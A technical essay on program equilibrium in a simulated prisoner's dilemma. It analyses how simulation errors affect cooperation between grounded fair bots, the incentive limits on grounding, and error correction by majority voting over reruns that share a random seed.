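Graceful degradation can be defined formally for errors in simulation. It means that a small error rate reduces cooperation by at most some multiple of that rate, and that the multiple doesn't grow with the depth of the chain.

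The grounded fair bot fails this test when errors are independent. For small errors the multiple is the mean depth, which is 9 at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01. An owner who fixes ε at 0.1 is guaranteed a loss of no more than nine times α, but a smaller ε makes the chains longer and the guarantee weaker. The bot passes if the only errors are false cooperations, because these never cause a loss between two grounded fair bots. It also passes if a single cause spoils a small share of runs and doesn't affect the rest, as in the earlier example of shared errors.

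The clever compiler saves time by recognising two grounded fair bots and skipping their nested calls. If the errors come from running simulations, skipping the calls also avoids those errors. However, the compiler could make an error of its own by misidentifying the opponent's program.

### Slips and uneven errors

The formulas above describe misreadings. If programs slip instead, a run of depth n has n+1 chances of an error and not n. With a symmetric slip rate s, a program first arrives at a move and then plays the other one with probability s, so

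c = s + (1−2s)[ε + (1−ε)c]

At ε = 0.1 and s = 0.01 this gives c = 0.915, compared with 0.924 for misreadings. The difference is small because a typical run already has many chances of an error, so one more hardly matters. At ε = 0.5, where the average run contains a single simulation, the loss roughly doubles, from 1% with misreadings to 2% with slips. Slips also limit what grounding can achieve, because even two programs that always cooperate without simulating would each defect by accident 1% of the time. Misreadings couldn't affect such programs.

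Error rates may also change from one level to the next. Number the levels from the top, so that the real program runs the simulation at level 1, and let δᵢ be the symmetric error rate at level i. The factors 1−2δᵢ then take the place of the repeated factor λ, and at a fixed depth

cₙ = ½ + ½(1−2δ₁)(1−2δ₂)…(1−2δₙ)

Reordering the levels only reorders the factors, so the product doesn't change. If every δᵢ is below 1/2, the product approaches a limit above zero as the chain grows only if the error rates have a finite sum.

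Suppose the error rate is 0.01 at level 1, a quarter of that at level 2, a ninth at level 3, and so on. These rates add up to about 0.016, and the bots cooperate at least 98% of the time at any depth. Suppose instead that the rate is 0.01 at level 1, half of that at level 2, a third at level 3, and so on. This sum grows without limit, so cooperation approaches 1/2, but very slowly. The bots still cooperate 95% of the time at depth 100 and 87% at depth one million. The condition is exact for endless chains but is of little use for predicting cooperation in the chains that a real computer would run.

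It is also hard to see why deeper simulations would be more accurate. One comment on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes giving each program a budget of computing steps, called gas, and letting it allocate part of that budget to its simulations. The deepest simulations would then have the fewest steps. If they used less accurate methods to stay within the budget, their error rates would rise with depth, and the sum would not be finite.

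Grounding softens this problem because few runs reach the deepest levels. An error at level i can affect only the runs that reach that level, a share of (1−ε)ⁱ. When errors are rare and ε is 0.1, cutting the false defection rate at level 1 by one percentage point raises cooperation by about 0.9 points, while the same cut at level 30 raises it by about 0.04. An owner with limited resources for improving accuracy should devote most of them to the simulations that the real program runs directly.

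### One well-grounded partner is enough

Two people who write their programs independently will probably choose different values of ε. Suppose A's bot has ε₁ and B's has ε₂. Each one's cooperation now depends on the other's:

c₁ = ε₁ + (1−ε₁)(β + λc₂)

c₂ = ε₂ + (1−ε₂)(β + λc₁)

When δ = 0.01, ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.01, the solution is c₁ = 0.981 and c₂ = 0.972. Two bots with ε = 0.01 would each cooperate only 67% of the time, so B's bot cooperates about 30 percentage points more often with A's bot than with one that shares its own ε. The two bots take turns in the chain, and A's bot has a 50% chance of ending it on each of its turns, while B's has a 1% chance. The mean depth is therefore about 2 counted from A's real run and about 3 counted from B's.

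Even if B's bot has no grounding at all (ε₂ = 0), the two still cooperate 98% and 97% of the time. This is the noisy version of Oesterheld's result that only one of the two grounding probabilities needs to be positive. With noise, the positive one must also be large compared with the error rate. If A's bot has ε = 0.1 and B's has ε = 0, they cooperate 87% and 86% of the time, compared with 92% when both have ε = 0.1.

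When A's bot has an ε of 0.5 and B's has 0.01, A's owner earns 2.93 on average and B's owner earns 2.97. B's owner does slightly better because B's bot defects more often than A's. But if A's owner had also chosen 0.01, both would have earned only 2.34, so A's owner gains from the larger ε even if B's owner does nothing in return. However, a bot with a large ε gives away more to programs that always defect, which limits how far an owner can raise it.

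Accuracy works differently from grounding. Suppose both bots have ε = 0.1, A's bot misreads 2% of its simulations, and B's bot misreads none. A's bot cooperates 91.9% of the time and B's 92.7%, almost the same as if both misread 1%. B's perfect simulator does little to protect B, because A's bot, which it simulates, still misreads its own simulations. B's owner earns slightly less than A's, 2.83 against 2.86, because A's bot makes more of the unprovoked defections. Improving a bot's simulator therefore also benefits the opponent, in this example more than the bot's own owner.

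### What the two players end up with

Each program cooperates with probability c, but the outcome of the game depends on both moves. The two real programs compute their moves through separate chains with separate seeds. If their errors are also independent, the probabilities multiply. For two identical bots, both cooperate with probability c², both defect with probability (1−c)², and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability c(1−c).

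| Outcome, with δ = 0.01 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 44.6% | 85.3% | 98.0% |
| Only A cooperates | 22.2% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Only B cooperates | 22.2% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Both defect | 11.0% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Average payoff to each | 2.34 | 2.85 | 2.98 |

In almost every failure at ε = 0.1, one player defects while the other cooperates. Mutual defection is rare because it requires an uncorrected error in each of two separate chains.

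The average payoff is 1 + 2c regardless of how the two players' moves are correlated, because each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's move. Cooper and colleagues call such payoffs additively separable. They prove that in games with these payoffs, the average payoffs in the program game match those in the last round of the corresponding repeated game, even though the two games can produce different combinations of moves.

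The two noisy bots, for example, draw their depths separately, whereas both players in the repeated game have played the same number of rounds when it stops. A long game therefore makes both players' last moves unreliable together. At ε = 0.01, both players cooperate in the last round of the repeated game 46.9% of the time, while both bots cooperate only 44.6% of the time. The average payoff is 2.34 in either case. The bots would also both cooperate 46.9% of the time if they could use one shared string of random numbers to determine when to stop, as in one of the settings that Cooper and colleagues study.

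In a game where cooperating alone was disastrous, two pairs of programs with the same c could get very different results depending on how their moves combined. The programs in one pair might defect together and get the modest payoff for mutual defection, while those in the other defected separately, leaving the one that cooperated with a very bad payoff each time.

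## Choosing the grounding probability when simulations are noisy

With a 1% error rate, two grounded fair bots cooperate 67% of the time at ε = 0.01, 92% at ε = 0.1 and 99% at ε = 0.5. A larger ε also saves computing time because the bots run fewer simulations, averaging only one each at ε = 0.5. But a bot that cooperates more often without simulating its opponent also punishes defection less often, so its opponent has less reason to cooperate.

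### How much grounding the incentives allow

Suppose A submits a grounded fair bot with a noisy simulator, and B's owner can submit any program. Let p be the probability that B's program cooperates with A's bot. A's bot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise reads "cooperate" with probability β + λp, so

c = ε + (1−ε)(β + λp)

B's owner receives 3c + (1−p), as in the error-free case. Putting in the new expression for c gives

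1 + 3ε + 3(1−ε)β + [3(1−ε)λ − 1]p

If B's program cooperates one percentage point more often, B's owner gives up 0.01 points directly. In return, A's bot cooperates (1−ε)λ percentage points more often, and each of those is worth 0.03 points. Cooperating pays as long as 3(1−ε)λ is at least 1, which means

ε ≤ 1 − 1/(3λ)

Without errors, λ is 1 and the limit is 2/3, as before. The limit drops to 0.66 at δ = 0.01 and 0.63 at δ = 0.05, so small errors barely change it. It reaches zero at δ = 1/3. Beyond that no ε works, because the bot copies so unreliably that defecting against it is better even if it never cooperates outright. The formula for slips is the same, with 1−2s in place of λ.

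False defections and false cooperations equally weaken B's incentive to cooperate, because λ depends on their rates only through their sum. False defections lower the payoff of an opponent that always cooperates, and false cooperations raise the payoff of one that always defects. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, CooperateBot earns 2.97 against the bot instead of 3, and DefectBot earns 1.33 instead of 1.30.

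*Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies*, an older analysis of repeated games, covers the case without grounding. In it, the opponent copies the player's previous move with a fixed probability. If the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same sum as the two payoffs for unequal moves (here 3 + 1 = 4 + 0), the player should either always cooperate or always defect. Cooperating is better when the probability of copying exceeds a threshold. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 2/3, equivalent to an error rate of 1/3.

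Other payoffs can lower the upper limit on ε. If cooperating adds b to the opponent's payoff and defecting adds 1 to one's own, the limit is 1 − 1/(bλ). In Howard's table, where b = 2, the limit is 0.49 at a 1% error rate, and no ε works once the error rate exceeds 25%. In a three-player game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, a defector gains 5 but loses 6 if the other players notice. Each of them notices with probability at least 1−ε, so ε can be at most 1/6 even with perfect simulations.

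Noise therefore narrows the usable range of ε by lowering the maximum that incentives allow and raising the minimum needed for an acceptable level of cooperation. For two bots to cooperate at least 90% of the time under the formula for random depth, ε must be at least δ/(δ + 0.125).

| Symmetric error rate δ | Smallest ε for 90% cooperation | Largest ε that incentives allow | Cooperation at the largest ε |
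|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 99.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 93.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 (too high) | 0.44 | 83.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 (too high) | 0.17 | 62.5% |

The two limits meet at an error rate of 1/7, or about 14%. Above that rate, two bots can't cooperate 90% of the time while also giving each other a reason to cooperate, unless their simulators become more accurate, for instance by running each simulation several times. A target of 99% cooperation requires an error rate below about 1.9%.

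The last column has a simple formula. At the largest allowed ε, the mean depth is 1/(3λ−1), and the loss of cooperation works out at

1 − c = α/(2λ)

For small errors, this is about half the false defection rate. Cooperation between two bots at the limit falls only gradually as errors increase, because their chains of simulations are too short for errors to build up. Each real program runs only about half a simulation on average.

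### What a larger ε gives away

So far a large ε looks attractive, but the incentive condition only ensures that an opponent has no reason to defect. Some opponents will defect anyway. The next table shows what happens at a 1% error rate:

| Grounding probability ε | Cooperation between two bots | Payoff to each of two bots | DefectBot's payoff against the bot | The bot's payoff against DefectBot |
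|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.8% | 2.34 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 2.85 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 96.3% | 2.93 | 1.62 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 97.8% | 2.96 | 1.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 2.98 | 2.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.66 | 99.5% | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.34 |

If ε rises from 0.1 to 0.3, two bots playing each other each gain another 0.11 points, but a bot loses 0.20 more points whenever it meets DefectBot. If ε then rises to 0.66, the two bots each gain only 0.03 more points, while the loss against DefectBot keeps growing at the same rate relative to ε, by another 0.36 points.

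The best ε therefore depends on how many opponents always defect. Suppose many owners use the same bot, a fixed share of their opponents are DefectBots, and the rest are copies of the bot. At a 1% error rate, the ε with the highest average payoff is 0.12 if half of the opponents are DefectBots and 0.41 if a tenth are. If fewer than about one in 23 are DefectBots, the best ε is the incentive limit. When a tenth are DefectBots, setting ε too high lowers the payoff only slightly. The bot earns 2.73 on average at ε = 0.41 and 2.72 at ε = 0.66, but only 2.65 at ε = 0.1.

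The best ε is roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate, so more accurate simulators need less grounding. For example, when a tenth of opponents are DefectBots, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.25% lowers the best ε from 0.41 to 0.21.

Some owners will submit DefectBot even though cooperating earns more, because they haven't worked out the incentives, and some programs won't do what their owners intended. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in a tournament fundamentally don't work, for example because they only check whether the opponent's code contains a certain string. He also recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway. Not all broken programs defect, but an owner entering an open tournament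 should probably not assume that defectors are as rare as one in 23.

A large ε can also cause opponents to defect when they would otherwise cooperate. PrudentBot, a program designed to take advantage of CooperateBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that PrudentBot and the grounded fair bot cooperate if θ is at most 1−ε. Otherwise PrudentBot defects. If θ is 0.9, PrudentBot cooperates with a bot whose ε is 0.1 and defects against one whose ε is 0.3. An owner who raised ε from 0.1 to 0.3 to protect against noise would then earn only 0.70 from an opponent that cooperated before.

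### Forgiving after the simulation

Instead of cooperating more often without looking, a bot could look and then sometimes forgive what it sees. Suppose it cooperates outright with probability ε, otherwise runs a simulation, and, if it reads a defection, cooperates anyway with probability g. This bot defects only if it doesn't cooperate outright, reads a defection and doesn't forgive it. If r is the chance that a simulation reads "defect", the bot defects with probability (1−ε)(1−g)r. A bot that never forgives but has a grounding probability of ε′ defects with probability (1−ε′)r. The two behave identically if

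ε′ = 1 − (1−ε)(1−g)

For example, a bot with ε = 0.01 that forgives 10% of defections behaves like a bot with a grounding probability of 0.109. At a 1% error rate, two bots of the same kind cooperate 93% of the time, whichever kind they are. But the forgiving bots' simulations nest to a mean depth of 99, compared with about 8 for the others. The forgiving bot wastes simulations because in 10% of cases it would cooperate whatever the result. If it decided at random whether to forgive before simulating, it could skip the simulation in those cases.

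Forgiveness also can't replace grounding altogether. With ε = 0 and any g below 1, a bot that forgives only after seeing the result of its simulation must wait for that simulation to finish. If both players submit such a bot, each simulation starts another and none of them finishes.

Filan made much the same observation in the interview. He described a program that sometimes cooperates in response to a defection, and said one could have "folded that into the initial probability". Oesterheld replied that games with many degrees of cooperation allow another kind of forgiveness. A program could always respond by being slightly more cooperative than its opponent, in the hope of moving both towards a good outcome, which differs from occasionally cooperating fully. The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so a program there can be slightly more cooperative only by randomising, and the equivalence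 holds.

It also assumes that the bot forgives all defections equally. A simulator that detects unreadable results can forgive only those, much as a bot might cooperate by default after a crash. In both cases, an opponent could cause the failure on purpose. If 2% of results are unreadable and the rest are correct, two such bots earn 3 each at ε = 0.1, compared with 2.85 if they guess at random when a result is unreadable. No amount of grounding within the limit does as well, because grounding makes a bot forgive clear defections as readily as doubtful ones.

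Research on repeated games had already turned to forgiveness to deal with noise. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat does drastically worse with even a little noise. He also found that adding some unconditional generosity can fix this without exposing a player to exploitation.

Two generous players cooperate more often the more generous they are, so they do best by being as generous as possible without making defection profitable. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) gives this limit for games without errors in which cooperating costs a player c (here a cost, not the cooperation probability) and gives the other player b. The paper calls a strategy a partner if it is never the first to defect and if two players who use it are in equilibrium with full cooperation. Among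 strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, the partners are those that always return cooperation and forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. In the game used here, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, so the limit is 2/3, which equals the error-free limit on ε.

With the payoffs Axelrod used in his tournaments (5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator), the greatest safe generosity is 1/3. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 simulations of evolving strategies settled at about this level. The limit on ε for the grounded fair bot in that game is also 1/3, so the two limits match under more than one set of payoffs.

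Molander's assurance about exploitation applies only to selfish opponents, which gain nothing by defecting against a generosity of 2/3. An opponent that defects for some other reason still does very well. In the table above, DefectBot earns 2.99 against a bot at this limit, and the bot earns 0.34.

### Whether two noisy bots are in equilibrium

Below the incentive limit, B's owner earns more as B's cooperation probability p rises to 1. But noise keeps the p of B's grounded fair bot below 1. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bot cooperates with A's bot 92.4% of the time and earns 2.85, while CooperateBot always cooperates and earns 2.97. The grounded fair bot is therefore not a best reply to itself, so two noisy grounded fair bots are not in equilibrium.

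This is because B's bot punishes A's bot for defections that were only errors, and A's bot punishes those punishments in turn. CooperateBot never starts such a sequence. Without noise there are no mistaken defections to punish, so both programs earn 3. The original equilibrium was therefore already weak, since B's owner could switch to CooperateBot without changing the payoff and would save computing time.

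The switch doesn't hurt A's owner, who earns 3.01 when B submits CooperateBot. But if A's owner expects CooperateBot, the best program to submit is DefectBot, which earns 4. If B's owner expects DefectBot, B should defect too, because CooperateBot would earn nothing. So two owners who each expect the other to submit a noisy grounded fair bot have a reason not to submit one themselves, and if they keep reasoning this way they end up at mutual defection.

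Tit for tat has the same weakness. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* explains that errors can reduce the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players to that of two players who move at random. Unconditional cooperators can also invade a population of tit-for-tat players, who can't tell them apart from other tit-for-tat players.

*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* gives payoffs for a noisy repeated game in which the players take turns. Tit for tat earns 104.5 against itself, while unconditional cooperation earns 176.6 against tit for tat. Unconditional cooperation earns 190.0 against itself, but unconditional defection earns 280.0 against unconditional cooperation. As in the program game, a player gains by switching from conditional to unconditional cooperation and, once the other player has also switched, by defecting.

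Noisy bots are still in equilibrium in two cases. In the first, all errors are false cooperations, so two bots always cooperate with each other and CooperateBot can't do better. The only requirement is then that ε stays within the limit.

The other case is when both bots have an ε exactly at the limit. The bracket in the payoff formula is then zero, so the payoff of B's owner doesn't depend on p. At a 1% error rate, every program earns 2.99 against A's bot, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and the grounded fair bot. Game theorists call a strategy with this effect an equalizer. In repeated games, according to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, such strategies "pin the opponent's payoff to a fixed value". Since no reply is better than any other, two bots at the limit are in equilibrium.

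This equilibrium is very weak, because B's owner would do equally well by switching to DefectBot. In *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026) point out that players who randomise in equilibrium must be exactly indifferent between the two moves, and that a small change in the payoffs can destroy that indifference. They exclude such equilibria from their analysis as fragile.

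A small mistake about the error rate has the same effect. Suppose both owners set ε to 0.66 because they believe the error rate is 1%, but it is really 2%. DefectBot then earns 3.00 against either bot, slightly more than the 2.98 that the bots earn against each other. If the true error rate is below 1%, CooperateBot is the best reply again. Owners can't know the error rate exactly, so they can't count on being at the limit, and it seems more sensible to leave a margin. With ε = 0.5, cooperating is worthwhile at any symmetric error rate up to 1/6, and at a 1% error rate the bots cooperate only about half a percentage point less often than at the limit.

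### Whether "almost an equilibrium" is enough

One reply is that exact equilibrium is too strict a requirement, because owners might not bother to switch programs for a tiny gain. Two programs are in an approximate equilibrium if neither owner can gain more than some small amount by switching.

For the grounded fair bot, the gain from switching to CooperateBot depends heavily on ε. At a 1% error rate it is:

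- 0.63 points at ε = 0.01
- 0.13 points at ε = 0.1
- 0.02 points at ε = 0.3
- 0.005 points at ε = 0.5

At ε = 0.01, the gain is more than a quarter of what the bot earns. For any fixed ε, the gain shrinks to zero as errors become rarer, but when ε is small, errors must be extremely rare before the gain becomes negligible.

This reply has another problem. People usually ignore small gains because pursuing them takes effort, but submitting CooperateBot saves effort, since it is about the simplest program one could write and never runs a simulation. An owner who wants to save trouble and computing time has even more reason to submit it.

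A better defence of the grounded fair bot is that its owner can't be sure whom it will meet. Against DefectBot, CooperateBot earns nothing, while the fair bot earns 0.89 at ε = 0.1. Suppose some opponents are DefectBots and the rest are grounded fair bots with the same ε. At a 1% error rate, the fair bot does better than CooperateBot if the share of DefectBots is above 39% at ε = 0.01, 12% at ε = 0.1, 3% at ε = 0.3 or 1% at ε = 0.5. So a few defectors are enough to make the fair bot the better choice at moderate values of ε, but at ε = 0.01 it takes many.

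This argument compares only two programs. An owner who can recognise DefectBot and the grounded fair bot from their code could do better than either program by defecting against the first and cooperating outright with the second. But that would require comparing program text, which simulation was supposed to avoid.

### Making the equilibrium firmer

Mistakes can sometimes help sustain cooperation. In a repeated game without errors, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation do equally well against each other, so unconditional cooperators can slowly become more common. The anthropologist Robert Boyd showed in 1989 that occasional mistakes can break such ties in favour of a conditional strategy. The strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including those that occur only by mistake. A version of tit for tat that accepts punishment after its own mistakes,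 much like Contrite Tit-for-Tat, meets this condition, but plain tit for tat doesn't.

The grounded fair bot can't copy that version because it has no access to its own previous move. It also has few alternatives. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* examines the 16 strategies that depend only on the last round and never randomise. When errors are rare, only three of them cooperate fully with themselves. Two of these, unconditional cooperation and the strategy that cooperates except after both players have defected, are never stable. The third, win-stay, lose-switch, is stable if the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost, as it is here, but the grounded fair bot can't play it either.

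Unlike a player in a repeated game, a program can read its opponent's code. In the interview, Filan sketched a bot that cooperates at once if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise behaves like a grounded fair bot. He doubted that this would help much, since the other programmer might have added some spaces, and the code would then no longer match.

With noise, this small addition helps more than he suggested. Two copies of the program never simulate each other, so they make no simulation errors and earn 3 each. If B's owner switches to another program, A's program no longer finds a match, so it simulates B's program. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, B's owner can then earn at most 2.97. Any switch, including one to CooperateBot, now lowers the owner's payoff, so the equilibrium is strict.

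The program also does much better than CliqueBot when the two texts differ. If someone adds a space to one copy, the programs fall back on simulation, cooperate 92% of the time and earn 2.85 each, whereas two mismatched CliqueBots would earn 1 each. But the mismatched programs are then two noisy grounded fair bots, and CooperateBot is again a better reply, so the equilibrium is strict only if the owners agree on the exact text.

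Filan's version had one more rule, to also cooperate outright with a plain grounded fair bot. With noise, this rule would undo the equilibrium, because the plain bot still defects by mistake 0.9% of the time against an opponent that always cooperates with it. It therefore earns 3.01, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by running the same program as its opponent.

### How tolerant a program should be

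Whether the noisy bot counts as robust depends on what robustness means, which nobody has settled. Oesterheld told Filan in the 2026 interview that when he and his co-authors presented their work on simulation-based programs at the AAAI conference, a game theorist at their poster found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. He added that although one of his own papers is titled "Robust program equilibrium", robust program equilibrium isn't a solution concept in the way that Nash equilibrium is. Many people find the idea compelling, but the papers don't formalise it.

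His example of what remains unclear was slightly uncooperative play: "If I defect 5% more, how much should you punish me for that?"

How heavily the grounded fair bot punishes extra defection depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, defecting 5 percentage points more often lowers the opponent's payoff by about 0.08, almost the same with a 1% error rate as without errors. At ε = 0.5 and a 1% error rate, the same increase in defection makes the bot cooperate about 2.5 percentage points less often and lowers the opponent's payoff by about 0.02. At the limit for ε, the bot cooperates 1.7 percentage points less often, and the opponent's gains and losses cancel exactly.

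To deter selfish opponents, a program therefore needs to respond to 5 points of extra defection with at least 1.7 points of its own. A stronger response gives some protection against DefectBot and against a misjudged error rate. But if the extra defections were accidental, it also punishes an opponent that meant to cooperate, and if that opponent is another grounded fair bot, it will return part of the punishment by defecting more itself.

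## Running a simulation several times to correct errors

Suppose a simulator misreads 1% of results. If it runs each simulation three times and takes the majority result, it is wrong only when at least two readings are wrong, about 0.03% of the time. This method works well against CooperateBot or DefectBot. But a grounded fair bot also runs simulations, and if every program in the chain runs several, the chain becomes a tree that may never stop growing. Taking the majority can also leave an opponent's occasional defections unpunished.

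### Trees that never finish

Suppose each bot cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent twice. At ε = 0.1, the real program starts an average of 1.8 simulations, which start 3.24 more, which in turn start 5.83 more. For any ε up to 1/2, the expected total number of simulations is infinite. Cooper and colleagues work through this case in an appendix because the numbers are the same for a bot that simulates two different opponents once each.

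Below 1/2, the programs may not halt at all. Let f(t) be the chance that the tree has at most t levels of simulation. Then f(0) = ε, and since a program that simulates must wait for both of its simulations,

f(t) = ε + (1−ε)f(t−1)²

If f(t−1) is at most ε/(1−ε), then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1−ε), which equals ε/(1−ε) again. The sequence starts below this value and so can never exceed it, however many levels we allow. The same method gives the chance of halting with three runs:

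| Grounding probability ε | Chance of halting, two runs each | Chance of halting, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 62% |
| 2/3 | 100% | 100% |

Cooper and colleagues prove that the chance of halting is below 1 whenever each program starts more than one simulation on average. Filan made the same point in the interview, saying that checking two things "explodes into a big tree". It doesn't help much if only one player runs more than one simulation. If A's bot runs two simulations, B's runs one, and both use the same ε, the programs are certain to halt only if ε is at least 0.29.

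### Getting away with occasional defection

Some opponents never simulate anything, so a bot can run them as often as it likes. Suppose A's bot runs such an opponent twice, with separate seeds, and defects only if both runs show defection. This rule makes false defections very rare. But suppose B's program defects at random with probability q. Both runs then show defection with probability only q², so without any errors B's owner earns

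3 + q − 3(1−ε)q²

At ε = 1/2, the best choice is q = 1/3, which means B's program defects a third of the time. A's bot then sees two defections one time in nine. B's owner earns 3 + 1/6, a gain of 1/6 over full cooperation, while A's owner gets 2.06. A smaller ε reduces B's gain, but never below 1/12.

A majority vote over three independent runs has the same weakness. At ε = 1/2, B's owner gains most by defecting about 13% of the time, though the gain is only 0.06. To correct errors, the bot has to ignore a single odd result, and an opponent's rare defection usually produces only one.

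The opposite rule is to defect if either run shows a defection. It catches rare defections almost twice as often as a single run, but it also nearly doubles the rate of false defections. Cooper and colleagues use a rule of this kind in a trust game. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep it all, or be fair and return $4. If player 1's program simulated player 2's only once and sent the money after seeing "fair", player 2 would do best by being greedy a quarter of the time, earning $2.25 on average instead of $2. In their solution, player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair. Player 2 then can't do better than always being fair.

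In that example, the extra simulation makes player 1 stricter. To correct errors, a bot needs to forgive errors more often without forgiving defection more often.

### Rerunning with the same seed

The bot can do this by controlling the seed. In Cooper and colleagues' model, a program's seed is an endless sequence of random numbers, and a simulator chooses the seed of any program it simulates. The bot reads the first number of its own sequence and cooperates outright if that number is below ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program three times, using the rest of the sequence as the seed each time, and takes the majority result.

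A program that bases its random choices on its seed makes the same choices in all three runs, so only fresh errors can make the runs differ. An opponent that defects on a third of all seeds defects in all three runs or in none, so the bot detects a defection a third of the time. At ε = 1/2, B's owner loses 1/6 by defecting this often, instead of gaining 1/6.

The shared seed also ensures that the tree of simulations halts with probability 1. Each simulated program passes on the rest of the same sequence, so every branch reaches the first number below ε at the same level. The tree is therefore exactly as deep as a single chain would have been.

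Deterrence even improves slightly, because the vote is more accurate than a single reading. At an error rate of 10%, the largest ε that the incentives allow rises from 0.58 to 0.65. But three runs with the same seed still show only one of the opponent's possible moves. In the trust game, player 1 would need two seeds to deter greed and several reruns of each to correct errors.

The method works only if the opponent takes its random numbers from the seed. A program that used the computer's clock instead could make different choices on each rerun, and occasional defection would be advantageous again. Cooper and colleagues address a related problem in games where each program has a shared random sequence and a private one. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, their simulator receives a special symbol instead of a move, and the bot can punish the program for this. The simulator only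 checks whether the program read those numbers, because no general method can determine whether its move depends on them. This is slightly unfair to programs that read the numbers for harmless reasons, but their owners can easily avoid the problem.

### Why one error in six is the limit

Suppose both players use the three-run vote and store nothing, so each rerun also repeats all the simulations below it. Let x be the chance that a single reading of a program is wrong. A vote over three such readings is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The program one level up then reads the result of that vote with error rate δ, so the chance of a wrong reading there is

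δ + (1−2δ)(3x² − 2x³)

If x is near 1/2, each vote multiplies x's distance from 1/2 by about 1.5, and each noisy reading multiplies it by 1−2δ. The distance therefore grows overall if 1.5 × (1−2δ) is greater than 1, which means δ < 1/6. The error rate then settles at a fixed level however deep the tree is, and for small δ the chance that a voted result is wrong settles near 3δ². If δ is 1/6 or more, errors keep building up and cooperation falls towards 50%, as it does with single runs.

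| Symmetric error rate δ | Cooperation with single runs, depth 10 | Cooperation with three-run votes, unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 67.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 55.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.15 | 51.4% | 77.0% |
| 0.2 | 50.3% | 50% |

The mathematician John von Neumann found this limit when he asked how a machine, or an animal's brain, could work reliably if its parts sometimes fail. His paper *Probabilistic Logics* (1956) begins with a memory unit that repeatedly passes a signal back to itself. Its accuracy decays by a factor of 1−2δ per cycle, just as cooperation does in a chain of single simulations. His remedy is to build each part three times and connect the copies to a "majority organ" that outputs the most common answer. If each organ fails 8% of the time, the error rate of the whole stays at about 10%.

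*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) gives a short derivation of the limit. An error rate of 1/2 always reproduces itself, so it is one solution of the equation for an unchanging error rate. Factoring out that solution leaves a quadratic that has two distinct real solutions only if δ is below 1/6.

The bot's vote is a simple comparison that is assumed to work, so the errors occur in the readings, unlike in von Neumann's design, where the majority organs can also fail. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) compares the two arrangements and shows that both have the same limit. But the final error rates differ. At δ = 0.01, the real program defects by mistake 0.03% of the time if its vote is perfect and 1.03% of the time if the vote fails as often as a reading.

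Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that when the parts form a tree, with the output of each part feeding only one other, no way of combining three results tolerates more noise than a majority vote. Larger votes raise the limit. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for every odd number of inputs. It is about 23% for five and 27% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number grows.

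Building a reliable computer is harder than these limits suggest. Von Neumann's rigorous proof that his construction worked covered only error rates below 0.73%, because a computation must combine different signals, whose errors add up before the next vote can reduce them. Hajek and Weller extended the proof to 1/6, but only for parts that fail at a constant, precisely known rate. Neither restriction matters much for the grounded fair bot, because the tree of simulations only has to preserve a single move, and a lower error rate than expected can only help.

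### What the reruns cost

With three runs at every level, a tree of depth n contains 3 + 9 + … + 3ⁿ simulations. At ε = 0.1, the mean depth is 9, which requires 29,523 simulations. One run in 24 reaches a depth of 30, which requires about 300 trillion.

These rare deep trees are so large that the expected number of simulations is infinite for every ε up to 2/3, which includes the whole range in which the bot can deter defection. Von Neumann had the same problem. His construction roughly triples the number of parts for each additional step, and he called it "impractical".

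Most of this work is repetition, which programs can avoid by storing results, a technique called memoization. Cooper and colleagues show that if at least two of the players have an ε below 1/2, their bots that look back over several rounds have an infinite expected running time without memoization. Memoization makes the expected running time finite, growing only as a power of 1/ε, as long as choosing a move from the results is quick.

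Ordinary memoization would make the vote useless, however. The second and third runs have the same inputs as the first, so the bot would look up the first answer in storage and count it three times. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the cooperation probability c would be 0.668, the same as with single runs. The bot must instead run the program three times and store only the result of the vote.

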